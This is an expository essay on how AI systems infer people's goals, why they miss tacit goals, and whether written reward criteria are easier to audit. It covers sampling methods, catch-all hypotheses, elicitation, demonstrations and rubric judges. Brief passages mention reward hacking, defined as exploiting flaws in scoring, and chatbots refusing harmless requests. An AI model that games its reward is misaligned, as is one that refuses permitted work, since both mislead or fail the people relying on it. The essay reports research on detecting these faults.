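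### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized Sampling is a prompting method that tries to recover some of the variety lost in preference training. The user asks for several answers with their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee and the probability of each. Zhang and colleagues reason that a model asked for one joke gives the most typical joke, while a model asked for a distribution gives a typical distribution, which contains different jokes. The user can also get more unusual answers by asking only for those below some probability.

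*Verbalized Sampling* reports that asking a model to write out a distribution of responses, rather than asking for a response directly, made its creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. More capable models tended to gain more. The finding stated in the title of *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) may help explain why this can work better than sampling from a model repeatedly.

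However, much of the gain may come from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared Verbalized Sampling with a plain request for all the answers to simple questions. With up to 20 answers, the older model GPT-4o covered 67 percent of the possible answers with the plain request and 62 percent when the prompt also asked for probabilities. A small Llama model covered 67 percent either way. Systems that already ask for a list of goals may therefore gain little from also asking for probabilities. The probabilities would also need to be checked against people before being used as the share who hold each goal.

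Schaeffer and colleagues tried five alternative prompts for metaphors, including one that told the model it was a poet who avoids clichés. With the most effective prompts, the most common idea fell from 48 to about 35 percent of the answers they could classify. But the share they couldn't classify roughly doubled, and the number of different ideas did not rise significantly. A proposer told to be original might similarly write "seeks communion with iron" when it means that the man wants to lift weights.

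Shen and colleagues changed the task more, by having a model describe the relations in a problem, find another field with the same relations and search there for a solution. For example, their method compares locating signals in the brain with locating earthquakes, because both use sensors outside a body that carries waves. It produced almost 3.5 times as many different fields and 1.3 times as many different solutions as the better of two simpler methods. A model that proposes human goals might likewise compare joining a gym with joining a choir, and so suggest that the person wants company, but the experiment did not test this use.

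### Narrow lists and biased lists

A narrow list of goals has expressibility bias only if the missing goals tend to be hard to describe. The lighthouse stories show that a model's output can be narrow without this bias. They rarely take place in a dentist's waiting room, although that setting is as easy to describe as a lighthouse.

A list can also be biased for reasons unrelated to how easily goals can be put into words. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, had Claude 3.5 Haiku write love stories about a nurse. Unless the opening said otherwise, the typical story was about a woman in a relationship with a man, even though a male nurse takes no more words to describe. Rios-Sialer argues that losing rare outputs particularly affects minorities, so a proposer might leave out their goals even when they could state them easily.

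Greater variety can even make expressibility bias worse for a while. Suppose that two goals are equally common among people, but the one that is easy to say appears in 1 percent of samples and the one that is hard to say appears in 0.1 percent. The chance that each goal appears on the list depends on the number of samples as follows.

| Samples | Easy goal listed | Hard goal listed |
|---|---|---|
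| 20 | 18% | 2% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% |
| 2,000 | almost 100% | 86% |
| 5,000 | almost 100% | 99% |

Increasing the number of samples from 20 to 200 makes the list longer and more varied, but widens the gap between the two goals from 16 percentage points to almost 70. The gap closes only when the number of samples is very large. A measure of variety alone would improve steadily as the number of samples grew.

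Preference training could produce such a gap even if the model starts out equally likely to state either goal. Suppose a base model states the easy goal in one stock phrase, with 10 percent probability. The hard goal has no stock phrase, so the model spreads the same 10 percent over ten wordings, with 1 percent each. If training squares these probabilities, the easy goal has a relative weight of $0.1^2 = 0.01$ and the hard one has $10 \times 0.01^2 = 0.001$. The hard goal is then one-tenth as likely to appear as the easy one, even though both goals are equally common and no rater disliked either.

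This prediction follows from Zhang and colleagues' formula, but they didn't test it in their experiments. It also assumes that raters reward the probability of the whole answer, whereas the test on 6,874 pairs used the average probability per token. Researchers could check the prediction by comparing how often a base model and its trained version state goals that are equally common among people, counting every wording of each goal. If the trained version lost mainly the goals without a stock phrase, its lack of variety would have caused expressibility bias. People could still put those goals into words, so this wouldn't explain why a model omits a standard like the baker's.

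Comparing models with people requires a record of the goals people have. In *Goals as reward-producing programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) collected one kind of goal, games. They showed participants a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys and asked each to invent a single-player game with a scoring system. The researchers translated the 98 games into programs and counted the structures in them, such as a ball being in motion or an object ending up in a bin.

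People's goals were also concentrated in a few common structures, with many rare exceptions. The five most common structures made up 47.5 percent of all occurrences, while 63 of the 126 structures appeared only once. The number of structures seen only once can also help estimate how many remain unseen. To test whether language models' goals are narrower than people's in this setting, a researcher could give the models the same room and request, translate their games in the same way, and see whether the common structures make up a larger share.

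It would be a poor test for tacit goals. Participants had to describe their games in words and give them a score, so a game that depended on a throw "feeling right" would have been hard to submit. Testing for the rarest goals wouldn't solve this, because even a very unusual goal can be described in one sentence. For example, Davidson and colleagues mention a man who set out to park in every space of a supermarket's car park.

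The researchers also recorded what participants did in the simulated room, and the recordings might reveal more than the descriptions. If a player kept repeating throws that already earned full points under her own rules, she might have been trying to meet a standard she hadn't written down. She might also have been practising, or just enjoying herself, so the researchers would have to ask her or change the game to find out.

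## Can missing goals be detected and recovered?

If a player keeps repeating throws that already earn full points, her written rules don't explain what she is doing. Such unexplained behaviour is the main sign that a goal is missing. A system has to look for this behaviour deliberately, because Bayes' rule only compares the listed goals with one another.

### Adding "none of these" to the list

One simple precaution is to add a catch-all hypothesis, which stands for every goal that isn't on the list. The catch-all must make predictions, or we can't use Bayes' rule to compare it with the other hypotheses. The woman who ate at the same restaurant ten times did so because she felt at ease there, but the assistant considered only "cheapest" and "nearest". Suppose it also has a catch-all that gives each of the five restaurants a probability of 0.2, and that all three hypotheses start out equally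 likely. "Nearest" gives her favourite a probability of 0.3, so after ten visits it is about 58 times as probable as either of the others, and its probability is 58/60, or about 97 percent.

The figure was 98 percent without the catch-all, so adding the catch-all as a precaution made almost no difference. A catch-all that predicts at chance beats the listed goals only if all of them predict worse than chance, so a partly right goal keeps the missing one from being detected.

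"Unspecified", the placeholder in GOOD, has a similar weakness. It loses to any listed goal that makes the user's remark even slightly more likely than it would be from a person with no stated goal. Adding "Unspecified" barely lowered accuracy in Ma and colleagues' multiple-choice test, so it was rarely chosen over a correct answer. But the list always contained paraphrases of the correct answer, so the test couldn't show how often "Unspecified" would be chosen when the correct goal is missing.

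A catch-all works better if it learns. Suppose it starts by giving each restaurant the same probability and then favours the ones she chooses. After $n$ dinners, $k$ of them at her favourite, it expects her to go there next with probability $(k+1)/(n+5)$. Its probability for all ten visits is

$$\frac{1}{5}\times\frac{2}{6}\times\cdots\times\frac{10}{14} = \frac{1}{1001}$$

This is about 169 times the probability that "nearest" gives them, and the catch-all ends with a probability of 99.4 percent. It becomes more probable than "nearest" at the third dinner. If her real goal had been listed, it would have been favored over the catch-all by about 107 to 1, so this catch-all doesn't outweigh a good explanation.

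The catch-all can still mislead. If she did want the nearest restaurant but chose it far more consistently than the assistant's model assumes, "nearest" would lose to the catch-all even though the list of goals was complete. The assistant could check by watching her in another city, where the nearest restaurant is a different one. A catch-all that only counts visits also can't help when every option is new, as when someone sorts photographs.

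### Testing the predictions

The assistant can also test its leading goal without comparing it to a rival. Someone looking for the nearest restaurant would go there about three times in ten, but this woman went all ten times. A stricter test uses held-out choices, which the proposer did not see when it wrote the candidate goals. This matters for language models because a model that sees every choice can write a "goal" that just lists them, such as "wants fish on Mondays and soup on Tuesdays".

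Written criteria can predict choices badly because they miss a goal or because some people choose erratically. A dense model (a neural network trained directly on people's choices) can help separate the two cases. If it predicts held-out choices better than the written criteria do, the choices contain a pattern that the criteria miss.

Researchers often measure such predictors by AUC, the chance that a predictor ranks a random preferred item above a random rejected one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. In an invented example, the written criteria reach 0.65 and the dense model reaches 0.75. The recoverable signal, which is the best available predictor's margin over chance, is then 0.25. The criteria capture 0.15 of that, or 60 percent.

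The other 40 percent could come from something other than a tacit goal. The dense model may have picked up something that influences choices without being anyone's goal, such as an item's position on a shelf. Or the proposer may have written poor criteria, and better ones would close the gap. A dense model also usually needs a lot of data, often pooled from many people, so it may miss what is peculiar to one of them. If it does no better than the criteria, both may have missed the same goal.

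### Asking the model what changed

An unexplained difference in behaviour can also prompt a language model to look for a goal. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) studies robots that learn from demonstrations and a written instruction. A language model reads the instruction and picks out the features of the scene that matter, and the robot ignores the rest. Told to "throw away the can", the robot would ignore a drill on the floor, even if the person had steered round it in the demonstration.

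The method looks for pairs of demonstrations that take clearly different paths even though the selected features are the same. GPT-4 then receives a description of the two starting scenes and is told only that the behaviour differed in a way the instruction doesn't explain. It lists possible hidden preferences, such as "avoid electronics", and gives each a probability. The system uses the most likely one to select the features again. GPT-4 gets no description of the movements, because they are hard to caption.

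Peng and colleagues simulated nine preferences, including picking only ripe tomatoes and sweeping food around a hot stove. The method tended to beat learning from the instruction alone, but the advantage was significant for only four of the nine. After demonstrations of avoiding a drill, a real four-legged robot also avoided a laptop. Most of its failures came from captioning errors.

The method depends on words both to find the pairs and to explain them, because the language model selects features from a written caption of each scene. If a baker keeps one batch of dough and sends another back, and the caption for both is "dough in a bowl", the method can detect that she acted differently, but the captions give the model no way to explain why. The simulated preferences were also widely shared and easy to describe.

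The robot asks the person when the model's probabilities are spread over several preferences. Twelve participants found describing a preference significantly less effortful than editing a list of features, and robots that used their descriptions did better than robots that guessed. But the spread measures only the model's uncertainty among the preferences it has listed, so the robot won't ask if the model assigns a high probability to a wrong one.

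### Learning from failed predictions

Mistakes can guide a proposer more directly than taking further samples or asking for several answers at once, as Verbalized Sampling does. Zhang, Lian and Li (2026), in *Verbalized Particle Posterior*, keep ten written hypotheses and revise them repeatedly. A language model uses each hypothesis to predict a batch of known answers, and a second call rewrites the hypothesis in the light of its errors. If $g$ is the old version and $g'$ the new one, the new version replaces the old with probability

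$$\min\left(1, \frac{P(\text{batch} \mid g')}{P(\text{batch} \mid g)}\right)$$

In the classification tasks, each correct prediction multiplies a hypothesis's likelihood by 0.95 and each error multiplies it by 0.05. A rewrite with one more error than the original therefore has a 1 in 19 chance of replacing it. Another version of the method also weights hypotheses by how well they predict and replaces weak ones with altered copies of strong ones.

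In one task, the model had to discover that a sequence of four numbers belonged to a class if its digits had an even sum. The weighted method classified every test sequence correctly in all three repetitions. An older method, run five times with an equal vote for each result, averaged 67.2 percent. In every repetition, at least one of its five runs scored 100 percent, but the wrong hypotheses outvoted the right one.

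The method would have an advantage for goals that are awkward to phrase, because it wouldn't penalize an unusual sentence that predicts well. It can't calculate the prior probability of a whole sentence, so it leaves the prior out when it decides whether to keep a rewrite. But the model still has to write the unusual sentence first, and it may keep producing stock phrases.

The seven tests used a single language model and small artificial data sets, such as points along a line. Human goals would be harder because people's choices are less regular. The method also took about 15 times as long as a single run of the older one. The researchers treat disagreement among the hypotheses as a sign of uncertainty, but ten paraphrases of "wants somewhere close" would agree even if the woman's real reason was missing.

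*MindZero* moves the search into training. The model writes $N$ goals $m_i$ with probabilities $q_i$, and its reward depends on how well they explain the person's actions $a$:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i \log\big[P(a \mid m_i)\,P(m_i)\big] - \sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i \log q_i$$

The first sum favours goals that are plausible in advance and make the actions likely. The second favours spreading the probability over several goals. For any given list of distinct goals, the best choice of $q_i$ is the posterior from Bayes' rule, and the reward then equals

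$$\log \sum_{i=1}^{N} P(a \mid m_i)\,P(m_i)$$

The sum inside the logarithm is the total that Bayes' rule divides by, so the training uses information that the division discards. A list earns a low reward if every goal on it explains the actions badly, even if one goal is much better than the others. In the restaurant example, adding the woman's real goal with the same prior as the other two would multiply the total by about 18,000.

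In simulated homes, help from a small model sped up a person's chores by 2.3 percent before this training and 19.1 percent after it. Without the second sum in the reward, the gain was only 5.2 percent. For 12 real participants, the speed-up was 2.6 percent with the untrained model and 19.7 percent with the trained one. Google's Gemini-3-Flash reached 23.4 percent, which wasn't significantly different from the trained model's result.

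This training probably does little for goals that are hard to express. In the household experiments, a language model estimates how likely the actions are given the wording of each goal, so a sentence it can't interpret gets no reward. The same model scores how plausible the goal is, and would give a low score to putting an apple in the dishwasher. This stops the proposer from raising its reward by including every object in the house in the goal, but it would also lower the score of a real goal that sounds odd. The people in the simulation pursued predefined kinds of goals, such as setting the table, so the gains came from goals that are easy to state.

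### Features without names

A system can also learn what matters to people without describing it. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) had 25 people design signals for Kuri, a small wheeled robot that finds lost objects. The participants chose videos, sounds and head movements to show, for example, that the robot was searching. They browsed up to a hundred options at a time and tried the appealing ones on the robot, about 73 each on average.

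The method, called CLEA, assumes that the options a person tried have something in common that the ignored ones lack. A neural network turns each option into a list of numbers, its features. For two options $A$ and $P$ that the person tried and one option $N$ that she ignored, training reduces

$$\max\big(d(A,P) - d(A,N) + \alpha,\; 0\big)$$

Here $d$ measures how far apart two options' features are, and $\alpha$ is a margin. The expression is zero when $N$ is at least $\alpha$ farther from $A$ than $P$ is. Training also uses examples where $A$ and $P$ are options she ignored and $N$ is one she tried, and it doesn't require anyone to explain why an option looked interesting.

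Another 42 people then ranked options, and the researchers used 70 percent of each person's data to predict the rest. CLEA combined with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input, produced the most accurate features for videos and sounds. For head movements, CLEA only tied with a network with random weights. The researchers also compared how efficiently a simple model could learn a person's preferences from the features. Some version of CLEA did best in 13 of 15 comparisons, but the best version varied.

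These features might capture standards that words miss. Dennler and colleagues point out that gestures of fear and excitement can involve nearly the same movements, although people interpret them very differently. A person could choose the right gesture without being able to say what distinguishes it. But the researchers didn't test whether participants could describe their preferences, and participants could filter the options by typing search terms.

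The drawback is that nobody can read the features. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) criticises several other ways of learning preferences because users can't easily inspect or adjust what the system has learned, and the same objection seems to apply to CLEA. Dennler and colleagues suggest showing people similar examples instead of a description.

### Written criteria with a learned remainder

A hybrid keeps the readable criteria and adds a dense model for whatever they miss. It scores an option $x$ as

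$$S(x) = \sum_i w_i c_i(x) + r(x)$$

where $c_i(x)$ is how well $x$ meets written criterion $i$, $w_i$ is the weight of that criterion, and $r(x)$ is the learned remainder. With enough data and a flexible enough remainder, the hybrid can predict as well as a dense model alone. In the earlier example, that would raise the AUC from 0.65 to 0.75.

However, the weights may then mean very little. For any number $t$,

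$$w_1 c_1(x) + r(x) = (w_1 + t)\,c_1(x) + \big(r(x) - t\,c_1(x)\big)$$

so the same predictions are compatible with any weight on the first criterion. A program that ranks flats could show a large weight on daylight while its remainder quietly cancelled it. A designer can avoid this by fitting the weights first, fixing them, and training the remainder only on the errors that are left.

The designer can also restrict the remainder to values between $-b$ and $b$, so that it changes the gap between two flats' scores by at most $2b$. If $b$ is 1, the remainder can reverse a 1-point lead on the written criteria but not a 5-point lead. A small $b$ keeps most decisions readable but restores less of the accuracy.

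The designer could also use the reversals to look for missing goals, by giving the proposer the pairs of flats that the remainder orders differently from the criteria and asking for a new criterion that explains them. If the new criterion predicts held-out choices as well as the remainder does, someone could have put the goal into words. If the proposer and skilled interviewers both keep failing to find such a criterion, the goal is more likely to be tacit.

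### Asking the person

Asking people is often the easiest way to find a missing goal. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 questioned people for up to five minutes about which articles they would read, which email addresses a website should accept, or when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. Other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences or labelled examples from an existing collection. GPT-4 then predicted how each of the 388 participants would judge new cases.

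The questions led to better final predictions than the written paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons, and in 7 of 10 when the measure also took speed into account. Yes-or-no questions did better than paragraphs in all three domains, though the study was too small to establish this for the moral domain. Participants generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing, and the questions raised considerations they hadn't anticipated.

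For email addresses, the paragraphs made the predictions slightly worse than having no information. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu". Predictions were significantly better than with no information only when GPT-4 invented example addresses for people to accept or reject. People may recognise an acceptable case more reliably than they can state a rule for it.

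Being questioned might also change what people want, just as analysing their reasons changed how students rated jams. Li and colleagues compared people who had been interviewed with people who had written a paragraph, and found no sign of this in the share of each group who said yes to each test question. But that comparison would miss individual changes in opposite directions that cancelled out. Writing a paragraph also involves putting preferences into words, so both groups might have shifted in the same way.

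Later work on asking questions mostly starts from preferences that people can state. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) remove answers from a user's profile step by step and train a model to ask the questions that would restore them. The training doesn't include goals that were never in the profile. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) studies when an answer is worth the annoyance of the question, and assumes that users know their own preferences.

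*Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) describes another way to find questions, for goals so obvious that nobody mentions them. In its example, a tourist asks for a route to an art museum. She doesn't know about the metro, so she assumes that any route will cross the river and pass through the city centre, and sees no need to say that she wants to do both. The system works out which places she would consider unavoidable and treats them as possible unstated goals. If one route can include them all, the system takes it without asking. Otherwise, it looks for the questions with the lowest expected cost.

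This method doesn't rely on a language model to think of the goal, but it does require a set of guesses about how the user believes the world works, and a user who can recognise a place she wants to visit when the system names it. The tourist can easily confirm that she wants to cross the river. But if the system asks the baker something like "Do you want the dough to feel right?", the baker will truthfully say yes and the system will learn nothing it can use.

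### Showing instead of telling

The baker could hand over two pieces of dough instead. *Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) compared demonstrations with language in a two-player game. The learner steered a robot to collect objects whose value depended on their shape and colour. The teacher could see the values and helped between rounds, either by sending messages or by playing the round again while the learner watched. Only some teachers could also see the shapes and colours on the learner's screen. The 164 pairs had the following average scores.

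| How the teacher taught | Teacher saw shapes and colours | Teacher did not |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstrations | 98 | 105 |

People who played without a teacher also averaged 59, so messages didn't help on average when the teacher couldn't refer to what the learner saw. Demonstrations worked about equally well whether or not the teacher could do this. A teacher who can't see that the valuable objects are pink can still collect them and let the learner notice the colour.

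Language had an advantage over demonstrations when teacher and learner saw the same things. The most valuable objects were circles of one colour. Learners who received messages from a teacher with a full view learned to value that combination properly, whereas those who watched demonstrations tended to favour circles of any colour. A demonstration does not show which feature of the chosen object mattered. *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) used simulated agents instead of people and found that demonstrations worked better on easy tasks, but language did relatively better as the tasks became harder.

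The game's rule was easy to put into words, and some teachers couldn't state it only because the researchers had hidden part of the screen. By contrast, the baker and her assistant may both be able to feel a difference in the dough but have no shared word for it. The experiment therefore supports using demonstrations to convey tacit goals only by analogy.

How a system should interpret a demonstration also depends on whether the person means to teach. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) found that people showing someone a task visited a wider variety of tiles on a grid than people simply doing it. They also retraced their steps more often, an average of 1.38 times compared with 0.10. A system that mistook this teaching for ordinary behaviour might conclude that the person likes retracing their steps.

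### Which repair fits which omission

Each repair suits some of the ways in which a person's goal can fail to guide the system.

| Why the goal has no effect | Repairs that could help |
|---|---|
| The model doesn't propose a goal that people often write about | Revising hypotheses after errors; rewarding the proposer for explaining behaviour |
| The person takes the goal for granted | Asking questions; looking for a preference behind unexplained differences in behaviour |
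| No short text captures the goal | Learning features from what people try; demonstrations; a learned remainder |
| The sentence is right but the executor misapplies it | Having the person judge examples; a learned remainder |

Detecting unexplained behaviour doesn't show which row applies. Asking the person questions is a sensible first step, because one answer may settle the matter and she can read the resulting sentence. If the new sentence still predicts her choices badly, the system can show the proposer the failures and test its next sentence on choices it wasn't shown. A learned remainder is a reasonable last resort, since it needs the most data and is the hardest to read.

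Sometimes it is best to leave the final choice to the person. An assistant with no information except that the baker rejects some batches of dough can set out several for her to press with her thumb. She picks the one she wants, and her choice gives the assistant a few more examples to learn from.

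## Are readable descriptions of a reward easier to audit?

The main reason to prefer written criteria over a learned remainder is that people can read them, which should help them audit a system, or check it for faults before relying on it. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed training a reward model, a neural network that learns from people's feedback to score what a system does, and suggested that natural language might make it much easier to interpret. But a reward model's internal workings may not match any short phrase, so researchers would probably have to train it to express them in words. Leike and colleagues warned that this training must not produce rationalizations, which sound right but don't describe what drives the scores.

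An auditor needs to spot bad written criteria, notice missing ones, and predict what the system will decide. Readable text helps more with some of these tasks than with others.

### Spotting a bad criterion

Developers often train reward models on preference data, in which people choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. The data record people's choices but not their reasons. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) present WIMHF, a method that finds recurring differences between the paired answers, uses a language model to name them, and estimates how each one affects people's choices. They applied it to seven datasets, including one from Arena, a website where the public votes between two chatbots' answers.

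In the Arena data, the feature with the largest effect was refusing the user's request, which lowered an answer's predicted chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Chatbots sometimes refuse harmless requests, so the feature's name alone doesn't reveal a problem. Movva and colleagues therefore looked at the examples where the feature was strongest. In those, one answer correctly refused a toxic request, the other often contained unsafe content, and voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe answer.

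The researchers reversed the votes in up to 1,000 of these examples and trained a small reward model on the corrected data. They tested it on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, which check whether a reward model gives its highest score to the right answer. A model trained on the original votes was right 8.9 percent of the time, far below the 25 percent expected from guessing. With 1,000 votes reversed, it was right 46.2 percent of the time. The 37% safety gain reported in the paper's summary is this increase of 37 percentage points in accuracy on one test, not a 37 percent fall in harmful behaviour. Accuracy on other subjects, such as mathematics, did not change significantly.

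This is good evidence that names help people find and fix a bad criterion. WIMHF learns only 32 features for each dataset, so an auditor can read all the names in a few minutes. However, other researchers had already found, without any list of features, that training on Arena data made models less safe. The names were most useful for tracing the problem to particular votes, which could then be corrected.

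An accurate name can also mislead. In the Community Alignment dataset, mentioning sustainability lowered an answer's chance of being chosen by 34 points. The examples suggested that sustainability had nothing to do with what people had asked. From the name alone, an auditor might conclude that these people didn't care about the environment, although 75 percent of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Even so, a reward model trained on their choices might penalize mentions of sustainability where they are relevant.

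He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, looked for bad criteria in finished reward models. They trained a language model to explain why a reward model had scored one answer above another. From its explanations of 50 pairs of answers, they identified six suspicious tendencies in one reward model, including scoring answers higher for padding and for repeating details the user had supplied. They then added these features to rejected answers and trained the reward model to keep rejecting those answers.

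Training with the named tendencies raised the reward model's accuracy from 70.2 to 78.7 percent on a test of reward hacking, which means earning high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2 percent, so most of the gain didn't depend on naming the tendencies. The names made more difference on a test of biased judging, where accuracy rose from 69.0 to 74.5 percent with them and to 70.1 percent with ordinary data.

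Separate criteria can also reveal problems that a total score hides. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) examines the scores that three readers gave six Korean students' essays and 24 essays by language models on 16 criteria. The language models' essays averaged about 18 points higher out of 100. The readers gave all of them the maximum score for spelling, so that criterion couldn't distinguish between them. The students did best, or tied for best, on creativity and natural Korean phrasing, but the readers agreed only weakly about these. A phrase such as "natural phrasing" may name a standard without explaining what meets it. With so few readers and student essays, this is only weak evidence.

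### Predicting what the system will decide

An auditor who knows a system's criteria also needs to know how it combines them. Suppose a program compares two flats on distance from work, price and quiet. The first is nearer and cheaper, and the second is quieter. A majority vote among the criteria picks the first, while a rule that prioritizes quiet picks the second. A language model given the same three criteria might pick either.

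*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of executor matters. The researchers used Inverse Constitutional AI, in which a language model looks at people's choices and writes a list of principles, called a constitution, that might explain those choices. To predict people's choices between new pairs of answers, they either gave the constitution to a language model acting as judge, or had a model apply each principle separately and took a majority vote.

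A majority vote is easier to audit than a language model judge, because anyone can check a vote count, while a model's way of weighing principles is hard to inspect. Across three datasets and six models, the two methods made the same choice 73.4 percent of the time, compared with about half if both had guessed at random. Filtering out weak principles and rewriting doubtful ones raised agreement to 78.4 percent. It also raised the vote's accuracy at reproducing people's choices from 60.7 to 64.6 percent, nearly matching the judge's, which rose from 64.5 to 65.5 percent.

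Even a simple rule can be unreadable in the wrong form. Clifford and colleagues prove that a decision tree that exactly reproduces a majority vote over $d$ principles, where $d$ is odd, needs at least

$$2^{(d-1)/2}$$

end points. For 29 principles, that is 16,384. "Count the votes and go with the majority" takes one line, but nobody could usefully read the equivalent tree.

Checking the count doesn't help an auditor predict the votes. When two models both considered a principle relevant to a pair of answers, they agreed on which answer it favoured only 72.2 percent of the time. Rewriting the principles raised this only to 73.0 percent. One model agreed with itself 80.5 percent of the time when it judged the same cases again. Differences in how the models read the principles therefore seem to account for about 8 points of the disagreement, and much of the rest comes from individual models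 being inconsistent. If a company replaces the model that applies its constitution, it should repeat the audit even if the text hasn't changed.

Sometimes the criteria don't settle the matter at all. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, give the example of someone who asks how to get to campus. One answer mentions two ways to travel and the cost, and the other recommends a single option in a few words. The rubric, or list of grading criteria, has four items, and each answer satisfies two of them. Let $x_k$ be 1 if the longer answer is better on criterion $k$, −1 if the shorter one is, and 0 if they tie, and let $w_k$ be the weight of that criterion. The longer answer wins if

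$$\sum_k w_k x_k > 0$$

Suppose a longer answer is better on two criteria and a shorter answer is better on two others. If the first two criteria have weights of 0.35 each and the others 0.15 each, the longer answer wins by 0.4. If the weights are swapped, the shorter answer wins by the same margin. A rubric without weights allows either result. Pan and colleagues call it "silent value completion" when a judge picks a winner without stating the trade-off it has assumed.

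In one test, the recent model GPT-6.1-sol compared 200 pairs of answers with conflicting criteria, seeing each pair in both orders. When the prompt didn't explain how to resolve conflicts, the model picked a winner in 176 of the 400 cases. In 119 of those (29.8 percent of all cases), it didn't state the assumption it needed to pick one. The model never picked a winner when a second prompt allowed one only if an answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. The second prompt also asked for a shorter output, so the rule may not explain the whole difference.

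Weaker judges broke even an explicit rule. Six open models without step-by-step reasoning were given the exact score on each criterion and told not to count votes. They still picked winners in between 9 and 81 percent of 1,345 conflicts. Whenever a model chose the same answer in both presentation orders, that answer had won on more criteria, contrary to the instruction. In a separate test, three models with reasoning switched on broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgements. A capable judge with a complete rule can therefore be quite predictable once the scores are known.

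The scores are harder to predict. Pan and colleagues also tested real answers for which four people had agreed that the criteria conflicted. Even with the explicit rule, GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner in 16 of 45 cases. It followed the rule each time but had scored the answers differently from the people.

People also apply the same criteria differently. In a dataset called MultiPref, raters compared answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and also made an overall choice. When Pan and colleagues applied their rule to each rater's own scores, it contradicted the rater's overall choice in 0.6 percent of 2,707 comparisons. When they used the average scores of the other three raters instead, the figure was 28.8 percent. Raters may have adjusted their own scores to match their overall choices, which would make the 0.6 percent figure misleadingly low. But the 28.8 percent figure shows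 that knowing someone's criteria and how to combine them isn't enough to predict their choices if they understand "helpful" differently from other people.

Designers can settle more comparisons with a rubric if they state limits on the weights. In another dataset with four criteria, Pan and colleagues required every weight to be between 0.2 and 0.4. An answer that wins on three criteria and loses on one then wins overall, because even the least favourable weights give 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.2. These limits settled about 2.5 percent more of the comparisons, but 3.9 percent of the added decisions contradicted people's overall choices, compared with 0.9 percent of the decisions that required no trade-off.

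Longer criteria aren't necessarily clearer. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a language model added qualifications and examples to criteria that experts had written, and agreement between automatic and human grading fell by 15 to 20 percent. Adding only short, relevant examples improved agreement.

Descriptions of a reward model can also be the rationalizations that Leike and colleagues feared. To test for this, He and colleagues edited answers. If a reward model favours explanations in ordered steps, adding steps to the lower-scoring answer should raise its score, and removing them from the higher-scoring answer should lower that answer's score. Both scores moved as expected for 38 to 48 percent of the features named by the trained explainers, and for 35 to 38 percent of those named by GPT-4o without this training. Some failures may have occurred because the language model that edited the answers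 changed other things as well. Still, an auditor who relied on these descriptions to predict the effect of a change would often be wrong.

The trained explainers did much better on an easier test. Between 82 and 92 percent of the time, their descriptions correctly indicated which of two answers the reward model had scored higher. But the explainers knew which answer had won when they wrote the descriptions, so a rationalization could also pass this test.

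### How well do people audit?

Most of these experiments used language models as judges. Research on human auditors is thinner, and much of it concerns other kinds of models.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, 2018) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants saw models that made identical predictions but differed in how many features they used and whether their workings were visible. People who saw a transparent model with few features were better at working out what it would predict, but no better at following its predictions when that would have helped them. Transparency also made people worse at noticing and correcting large mistakes, probably because of information overload.

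The same display can therefore make a system easier to predict and its mistakes harder to notice. The mistakes in these experiments were wrong predictions by statistical models. A bad criterion written as a sentence, such as one that rewards answers to toxic requests, may be easier to recognise as a fault than a wrong number. But the experiments are a good reason to test whether a readable description helps people find faults instead of assuming that it does.

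*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) gives a more favourable result. In the study, 124 people without a background in AI tried to understand a program that played a simple strategy game. Some saw a breakdown of the rewards behind each decision, some saw which parts of the game had most influenced the program, and others saw both or neither. People who saw both described the program significantly better than people who saw neither. Those who saw only the rewards had the most insight into subtle points, such as the program's "paranoia". People needed different explanations in different situations.

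In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sanneman and Shah (2021) knew of no experiment that used human participants to compare a broad range of reward explanations across several domains. They also found no comprehensive way to measure how well a person understands a reward function. One earlier study asked people to identify a program's best course of action after watching examples of its behaviour. This task tests whether people can predict what a program will do, but someone could pass without noticing that the reward leaves out something important.

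Movva and colleagues had three machine-learning researchers assess 47 features that predicted people's choices. The researchers rated all 47 as interpretable and 41 as helpful, but they didn't have to find any faults. A more direct experiment would plant faults in a reward, such as a harmful criterion, a strange trade-off and an omission. One group of auditors would get the written criteria, another a dense reward model to test, and a third both. The experimenters could then count how many faults of each kind each group found in the same amount of time.

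### Noticing what isn't there

A list of criteria doesn't show what its writer left out. A woman who asks for a flat that is "near work, cheap and quiet" may care about nothing else, or she may also care about daylight. To tell which, an auditor needs something to compare the list with, such as his own experience of choosing flats, a list from another source or the woman's actual choices.

Leike and colleagues recognised this problem when they discussed dividing a difficult evaluation into parts. They suggested having one AI system propose the division and another point out what the division omits. That can work, provided the second system doesn't overlook the same things.

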